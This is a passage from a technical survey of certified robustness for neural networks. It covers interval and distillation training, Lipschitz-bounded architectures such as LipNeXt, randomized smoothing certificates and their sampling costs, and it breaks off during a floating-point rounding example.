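Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD part with distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Their teacher was an adversarially trained network that a verifier couldn't certify. The student had to give an adversarially changed image the same probabilities that the teacher gave the original, while the interval loss kept the student's bounds tight. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 20%, the distillation loss is lowest when the student's score for "cat" leads its score for "dog" by log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's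 finite target makes the loss smoother.

The table compares these methods on the same seven-layer architecture. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 88.7%, about 0% | 78.7%, about 0% | 46.8%, about 0% |
| Interval | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
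| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 36.0%, 27.7% |
| Distillation with intervals | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |

Mixing helps a great deal at the small radii. At 8/255, it improves ordinary accuracy by several points but hardly changes certified accuracy.

Some of the progress reported in earlier papers came from weak baselines. Mao and colleagues fixed errors in how published code normalised values across batches of images, and they tuned every method. MTL-IBP's lead over interval training in certified accuracy then fell from the 10.4 points in the original papers to 8.4 at a radius of 2/255, and from 0.5 points to 0.1 on MNIST at a radius of 0.3.

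Small differences between recent methods need similar caution. CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, had a certified accuracy of 64.6% at 2/255 in its developer's tests. When Melis and colleagues reran it with their teacher and the settings they had tuned for their own method, it reached 59.8%. Their method beats the published figure by half a point, so this is weak evidence that it is better.

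### How much verification remains

Training on bounds makes verification possible but not always quick. Ladner and colleagues report on six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP for a new VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. The benchmark's designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
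| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Overall, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (4.99%) timed out. At 2/255, so many checks timed out that it is unclear which CIFAR-10 network is more robust, even though the wide network has the lower certified accuracy. Depending on how many of the undecided images are robust, the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network's time-outs alone took about 17 days of computing. At 8/255, few checks timed out, but the networks were much less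 accurate.

The benchmark contains ten images per network, chosen to include hard cases. For each network, four images had taken less than 100 seconds to settle, three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three had timed out. Under the competition's time limits, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 cases, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple, the entrant that doesn't split cases, also found 11 counterexamples but produced no proofs. Even on networks trained for certification, these proofs needed more than bound propagation.

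### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

SortNet, which has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design, had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. It certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. At 2/255 it certified 56.9%, less than the mixed methods did.

Most Lipschitz-bounded networks use ℓ2, where the certificate is easy to derive. Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and suppose that its Lipschitz constant is at most L:

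‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

The lead of class y over class j is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so a change δ can lower the lead by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The answer can't change while this is less than the margin, and therefore

r*(x) ≥ margin / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28, about twice the commonly used radius of 36/255. Certifying 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and certifying a radius of 1 requires 1.41. Calculating the certified radius takes one run of the network, whereas a verifier may take 1,000 seconds.

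A known L gives useful certificates only if the margins are large, so the training loss has to reward large margins. A simple choice is max(0, √2·L·ε − m), where m is the margin, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. This loss stays positive until the image is certified at radius ε. GloRo, a 2021 method, adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε, and trains with the ordinary cross-entropy loss over all the classes, including the added one. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.7, L is 1 and ε is 36/255, the abstain score is 0.9 and the image is certified. If the runner-up scores 0.9 instead, the abstain class wins with 1.1 and the image is not certified at that radius.

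### Why ordinary networks have poor Lipschitz bounds

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid L but usually a very loose one, as it was for AlexNet. Suppose the first layer leaves x1 unchanged and multiplies x2 by 3, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. The second layer takes a weighted sum of these two values with weights (3, 1), so its constant is √10 ≈ 3.16. The product is 9.49, but together the layers compute 3·x1 + 3·x2, which has a constant of only √18 ≈ 4.24. The product is too large because the first layer magnifies x2 the most, while the second layer is most sensitive to the value that comes from x1.

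In this example, the certificate is too small by a factor of 2.2. If that factor compounded ten times in a deep network, the certificate would be about 3,000 times too small.

A more accurate L would not be enough, because ordinary training also leaves the decision boundary close to the images. Brau and colleagues show that, for one CIFAR-10 image, the margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, falls from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. No valid certificate for that image can exceed this distance, which is about half of 36/255, however accurate the Lipschitz constant is. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

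### Layers that preserve length

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact for linear layers that preserve the length of every vector. Such a layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix W, such as a rotation or reflection, for which WᵀW is the identity. Any number of these layers composed together has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so depth doesn't loosen the bound.

A gradient step normally turns an orthogonal matrix into one that is not orthogonal. Training can penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but this only keeps W close to orthogonal. Other methods compute W from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has a single free number t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t, so W remains a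 rotation whatever value training gives t.

The activation function also affects the certificate. ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, which discards differences between inputs and shrinks gradients. A ReLU network can compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of the network's two layers has a constant of √2, so their product is 2 and the certificate is half what the true constant would give.

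Sorting pairs of values avoids this loss. The first layer can output x/√2 and −x/√2, which a sorting activation orders as |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The output layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, giving |x|. Both layers now have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of their constants is also 1. Networks with this activation, called GroupSort, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses ℓ∞ and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2. They also cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks can do the same if they have connections that skip layers. It is unknown whether either result extends to several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

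### When the certificate equals the distance

Even with a correct L of 1, a certificate can be smaller than the true distance, because the score may change more slowly than L allows. Suppose a classifier with one input x has a score that equals x up to x = 1 and rises half as fast after that. At x = 3 the score is 2, so the certificate is 2, but the boundary at x = 0 is 3 away.

The two are equal if the score changes at the full rate all the way to the boundary. For example, the score g(x) = ‖x‖₂ − 1 has a circle of radius 1 as its decision boundary. At (3, 0) the score is 2, and the nearest boundary point, (1, 0), is 2 away. The gradient of g has length 1 everywhere except at the origin. Brau and colleagues call classifiers with this property signed distance classifiers, because the size of the score is the distance to the boundary and its sign gives the class.

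For a signed distance classifier, one run of the network gives r*(x) in ℓ2. The hardness results for exact distances apply to general ReLU networks, so they do not rule this out. But it is difficult to guarantee that the network gives the exact distance everywhere. The theorem that Brau and colleagues cite assumes a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 in a region around the boundary, and it guarantees the exact distance only near the boundary. It also covers only two classes with a single score. The exact distance can still be tiny, so the network also needs training that moves the boundary away from the images.

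### LipNeXt and the billion-parameter test

Lipschitz-bounded networks long had a reputation for failing on large datasets, partly because keeping the layers orthogonal was slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to keep them orthogonal and trained networks with one and two billion parameters.

The optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the product is also orthogonal. The exact multiplier is the matrix exponential of the training step A, which is slow to compute. Steps in large networks are small, so the optimiser uses the approximation I + A + A²/2 instead. When A has size 0.05, the first omitted term, A³/6, is at most about 0.00002. These errors build up, so after each pass through the training data, the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

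LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution within a single channel, with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel in one of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered ordinary accuracy from 85% to 62%.

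The table gives the results on ImageNet. Each cell lists accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ℓ2 radii. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded convolutional networks, and "generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
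| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy 3 points higher than earlier work at the smaller radius and 8 points higher at the larger. The 3-point lead doesn't hold against BRONet trained with generated data, which is only 0.5 points below the largest LipNeXt and slightly above the one-billion-parameter version. The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. The 8-point lead is over LiResNet, a much smaller network.

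Other comparisons favour LipNeXt. It used no generated data on ImageNet, and its ordinary accuracy is 4.7 points above BRONet's best. It also trains faster than its parameter count suggests. On the same type of machine, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. The design itself seems to help modestly. At similar sizes and without generated data, LipNeXt certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet, and 32.0% of TinyImageNet images, compared with 29.0%.

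To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at radius 1. They widened a 32-layer network in four steps, each roughly doubling the number of parameters. Certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points per step, from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 layers reached only 26.9% and 128 layers 26.8%. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result of the five depths tested.

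### Attention and text

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies together terms that depend on its input, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows, like the slope of x², which is 2x. The limited range of pixel values in real images bounds the slope, but that bound can be far too large to give a useful certificate.

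Several designs replace these products with something easier to bound. One uses the negative squared distance between two vectors, but its bound gets worse for longer sequences. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the usual normalisation layers. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues considered these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification, and knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

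The certificate also works for inputs other than images and distances other than ℓp norms. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 text classifier in which every layer has a known Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. One run of the network certifies that its prediction won't change within a certain number of edits, without checking every possible edited text.

### Accuracy, expressiveness and size

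On ImageNet, networks trained for certification are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly, while ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, reaches about 76%. On CIFAR-10, the gap has nearly disappeared at small radii. With generated data and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. In *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller ordinary ResNet-18 reached 93.0% without generated data.

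In ℓ∞ at 8/255, how much accuracy certified training loses depends on the comparison. With the seven-layer network, Mao and colleagues measured 35.9% accuracy under attack after PGD training and 42.5% after a stronger form of adversarial training. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 35.4% is close to the first figure, although its ordinary accuracy is 24 points lower. But adversarial training benefits from much larger networks and datasets. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. Part of the difference between 74% and 35% may come from scale, and attacks can overestimate robustness.

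Accuracy may be lost because a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't represent a good classifier. Chiron and colleagues' results seem at first to support this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of L and certified them at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| L | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
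| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

But dividing every score of the last network by 128 gives a network with L = 1, the same answers and the same certificates, since the margins shrink by the same factor. An accuracy of 88.6% is therefore possible with L = 1. L changes the effect of the cross-entropy loss. When L is small, the scores can't differ much, so the loss stays high until the margins are wide, whereas a large L allows a low loss even with the boundary close to the images.

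The certificates also become looser as L grows. The network with L = 128 still classified 33% of images correctly under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius at which it certified fewer than 1% of images.

Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, chooses L automatically by making the network's confidence match its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, it finds the number T that the scores would have to be divided by to achieve this, then divides L by T. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, with an ordinary accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%. Adding a margin requirement to the loss lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that matching confidence to accuracy doesn't necessarily maximise certified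 robustness.

A Lipschitz limit need not prevent accurate answers. Suppose images of class A are always at least 2ε away from images of class B. Let g(x) be half the difference between the distance from x to the nearest training image of class B and the distance to the nearest one of class A. Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On training images, g is at least ε for class A and at most −ε for class B, so every training image has a correct certificate at radius ε. This classifier copies the label of the nearest training image, which works poorly on new photographs. The difficulty is finding a function that is equally robust on images outside the training set.

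The amount of training data therefore matters. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the 256-million-parameter network reached 79.2% at 36/255 and 54.9% at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much data as the one before.

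Increasing size alone also improves certified accuracy slowly on the full ImageNet dataset. Going from one to two billion parameters raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling added 0.9 points, certifying 50% of images at 36/255 would take about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion parameters. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, however. Hu and colleagues also did not combine the larger networks with generated ImageNet data, which had raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points without adding parameters.

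## Certifying a classifier averaged over noise

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of it. It requires only these predictions, unlike the certificates in the last two sections, which all depend on the network's weights.

Let f be a network (the base classifier) and σ a noise level. A noisy copy of an input is the input with independent normal noise of mean 0 and standard deviation σ added to each value. The smoothed classifier assigns an input the class that f most often assigns to its noisy copies.

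The two-input network from the first section classifies 97.5% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) as A when σ is 0.25, so the smoothed classifier also answers A. When σ is 2, the network classifies only about 40% of them as A, and the smoothed classifier answers B.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

Two groups first proved guarantees for smoothed classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then found the largest radius that the vote shares can guarantee, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

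Suppose there are two classes, and f assigns class A to a fraction pA of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker changes x by δ, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ. We know nothing about f except pA, so we have to find the classifier that assigns A to a fraction pA of the copies before the shift and to the smallest possible fraction after it.

The shift makes some points more likely to occur as noisy copies and others less likely. For a point z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

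exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The worst f assigns A to the points with the lowest ratios until they make up the share pA, and assigns B to the rest. The A points therefore form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

The problem now has one dimension. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The flat boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. The shift moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.64 for a share of 90% and 1.16 for a share of 99%.

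With more classes, let pB be the runner-up's share. In the worst case, the runner-up occupies a half-space on the far side, where the shift gains it the most votes. The two shares become equal when Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ, so the certified radius is

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Most implementations set pB to 1 − pA, which gives σΦ⁻¹(pA) again. This can make the certified radius much smaller when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If pA is 60%, pB is 10% and σ is 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

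No proof based on the vote shares alone can certify a radius larger than R, because the half-space classifier produces exactly these shares and its vote changes just beyond R. For a linear base classifier, R is the exact distance. The classifier with weights (3, 4) and score 2 has an ℓ2 distance of 0.4. With σ = 0.5, 78.8% of the noisy copies get the same label as the original input, and 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.788) is 0.4. For the two-input network at (0, 0), R is 0.49 with σ = 0.25 but only 0.12 with σ = 1, because the extra noise lowers the vote share enough to outweigh the larger σ.

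The theorem also amounts to a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues note a later proof that Φ⁻¹(pA), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every f. Averaging over noise therefore bounds how fast this quantity can change with the input, without restricting the network's weights.

### From votes to a certificate

The exact shares are out of reach for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

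1. Choose σ.
2. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Run it on a large number of new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
5. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

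The second sample has to be new because the candidate class may have won the first one partly by luck, and reusing that sample would then tend to overestimate the class's share. If the classifier assigns the candidate class to 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on that share is about 98.9%, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.15.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true share were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, p is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81. The table gives the largest certifiable radius for each sample size.

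| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. This is why published curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at some radius, even for a base classifier that gives every input the same answer. Close to the limit, a few copies with a different answer are enough to lose the certificate. For example, certifying a radius of 3 with σ = 1 and 10,000 copies allows at most three such copies.

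Large radii therefore need a large σ, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images and at small radii. Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but the theorem requires the votes on the original and altered images to use the same σ, and an attacker's alteration might change the σ chosen. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ may vary between inputs as long as it is constant within each certified region.

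### The cost of the samples

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes 100,000 forward passes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for ResNet-50 on one graphics processor. Certifying all 50,000 images in the usual test set would take five billion passes, which *RRISE* (2026) estimates at over 1,500 processor-hours, so researchers usually test between 100 and 1,000 images instead. The passes are independent, so many processors can share them, but the total computation stays the same.

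*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the passes. It replaces all but the last layer with a linear approximation around x, estimates how noise would spread the scores, and draws samples from a distribution fitted to that estimate. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

Lin and colleagues present the radius as a formal guarantee, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution. They derive the linear approximation for small noise, whereas noise with σ = 0.25 moves a 224 × 224 colour image an ℓ2 distance of about 97. Without a proved limit on the approximation error, the radius is an estimate, like a CLEVER score.

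### Whose distance the certificate bounds

R is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's minimal adversarial distance. The base classifier's own distance can be much smaller. Take a classifier with one input that answers B between 0.01 and 0.02 and A everywhere else. At 0, its distance is 0.01. With σ = 0.5, only 0.8% of the noisy copies fall in the B interval, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.2. (The 0.8% is a density of wrong answers, not a distance.)

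So smoothing can't measure the distance of a network that runs without the vote. It also can't confirm or correct the distance an attack finds for that network, or show which of two such networks is more robust. If the deployed system takes the vote for every input, only the smoothed classifier's distance matters.

In deployment, classifying an image uses far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the two leading classes almost equally likely, so the system may often abstain, though it will rarely give a wrong answer.

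A certificate can also be false, with a probability of at most 0.1% per image at the usual settings. Over 50,000 images, that allows up to 50 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses and say that lowering it takes many more samples. However, cutting the error probability to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of samples would restore it. No number of samples brings the probability to zero, so a user who needs certainty has to use a deterministic method.

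### Getting good votes from noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one classifies noisy images poorly, so it gets small radii or none. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194 on a 224 × 224 colour image, over a hundred times the radii that smoothing usually certifies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. With ResNet-50, they certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.

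*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) keeps an existing classifier and adds a second network that removes the noise from its input. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as a single base classifier, so a poor denoiser lowers the vote share and therefore the radius, but can't make the certificate invalid.

The first denoisers worked poorly, with 33% certified at a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. The model trains on images of the form √α · x plus noise with standard deviation √(1 − α), where x is the original image and α depends on the noise strength. To use the model for smoothing, one finds the strength at which σ² = (1 − α)/α, multiplies the noisy image by √α, and runs the model once.

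Generating an image normally takes many denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues found that one step gave better votes, because the usual procedure adds fresh noise at each step and creates details that can change the image's class. Training the denoiser on many noise strengths also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 60% of the time with a denoiser trained only at that strength and 72% of the time with the standard diffusion model.

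### Results on ImageNet

Two methods from 2025 improve on this. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) keep the diffusion model and retrain the classifier. They adjust random noise by gradient steps so that the denoised image misleads the classifier, then train on the result. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) drop the separate denoiser and train a single vision transformer, first to represent an image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then to classify images.

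The last four columns give the percentage of images certified at each ℓ2 radius.

| Method | Model | σ | Copies | Images tested | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50, 26 million parameters | 0.25–1 | 100,000 | 500 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | denoiser (552 million) and classifier (305 million) | 0.25–1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
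| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | one vision transformer | 0.25–1 | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | denoiser (552 million) and classifier (87 million) | 0.5, 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

Each row combines the best results from several values of σ, so no single smoothed classifier achieves all of its figures. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the classifier with σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1, because 10,000 noisy copies are too few to certify any image at that radius with this σ. The classifier with σ = 1 certified 13.1% at a radius of 3 but only 50% at 0.5, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 60%, compared with 82.8% for the σ = 0.25 classifier.

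Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures at all four radii, but they tested only 100 images. Sampling error alone gives their 64% a range of about 55% to 73%, and the low end is close to Carlini and colleagues' 54.3%. Better evidence for the method is that it also beat Carlini and colleagues' approach when Hedayatnia and colleagues ran both with the same small classifier. In those runs, Carlini and colleagues' approach certified 54% at a radius of 1, or 59% with ordinary retraining on denoised images.

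Lei and colleagues report a large lead over the diffusion approach, but they reran that approach with a smaller classifier, which certified 41.4% at a radius of 1 instead of the original 54.3%. Compared with the original results, their model is behind at radii of 0.5 and 1 and slightly ahead from 1.5. Its clearer advantage is speed. On the same processor, it took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 copies, while the diffusion approach took nearly 4 minutes with 10,000. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and repeats this for every copy, took 52 minutes.

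Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than deterministic methods do. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of images, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. Part of this lead may come from their classifier's extra training data, which LipNeXt did not have. The lead is smaller on CIFAR-10, where training data can be matched more closely. A smoothed system whose denoiser and classifier saw only CIFAR-10 images certified 63.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 55.8% at radius 0.42 for LipNeXt trained with generated images. However, LipNeXt needs only one forward pass per certificate and has no chance of error from sampling.

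### Why ℓ∞ radii are small

On an image with n values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R gives an ℓ∞ certificate of radius only R/√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388, and certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 3.04. With 100,000 noisy copies, this requires σ to be at least 0.8, or 80% of the brightness range. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, which requires σ to be at least 3.2.

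Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms as well as normally distributed noise suits ℓ2. For ℓ∞, three groups showed in 2020 that changing the noise cannot remove the factor of √n. Blum and colleagues proved that noise which certifies a radius of ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order at least √n · ε in almost every pixel. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of noise that is independent in each value, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Yang and colleagues found a limit of the same order for all proofs that use only the vote shares. A method that also used information about the network's internals could avoid these limits, but it would lose the main advantage of smoothing.

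The effect of the limit depends on how much noise the images can withstand. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels gives the classifier 16 noisy readings of each original pixel. Their average has a quarter of the noise, so σ can be four times as large, which cancels the fourfold increase in √n. Extra pixels that only repeat existing ones therefore need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius. However, few images remain recognisable at the σ that a useful ℓ∞ radius requires.

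The conversion works well for small images and small radii. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. At that ℓ2 radius, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images with a classifier that was pretrained on extra data and had 91.2% ordinary accuracy. The best deterministic ℓ∞ result at 2/255 in the previous section was about 66% certified accuracy, with 83.5% ordinary accuracy. But covering 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy was already down to 36% at a radius of 1, about what deterministic training achieves at 8/255. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues' 29% at an ℓ2 radius of 3 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius just under 2/255.

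### Generated answers and text

Smoothing needs a fixed set of classes to vote on, but a model that writes text can give a different reply to every noisy copy of its input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the replies, for example into harmful and harmless ones, and certifies the majority label. With Gaussian noise on the image, the certificate gives an ℓ2 radius within which the majority label can't change, although the wording of the replies may. The certificate depends on the added classifier, because a harmful reply mislabeled as harmless counts as a harmless vote.

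Each vote requires generating a whole reply, so the number of samples matters even more than for image classifiers. A hundred replies with the same label certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, or 0.75 when σ = 0.5.

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but words can be blanked out at random instead. Suppose the noise blanks each word of a text with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces k words. If the noise blanks all k of them, the original and altered texts give identical noisy copies. This happens with probability 0.9ᵏ, so the attack can change any class's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ. A class with 95% of the votes keeps its majority for up to five replaced words, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is about 41%. This certificate doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, which shift the words after them.

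## Checking that a certificate holds for the deployed program

A certificate is a theorem about a function on the real numbers. The deployed program computes a slightly different function, because a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. So even if the theorem is correct, the program's answer can change within the certified radius. Verifiers are programs too, so rounding or a bug can make them return a false certificate. Both problems are separate from the sampling error of randomized smoothing.

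### How the order of an addition can change the answer

Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose class A's lead over class B is the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

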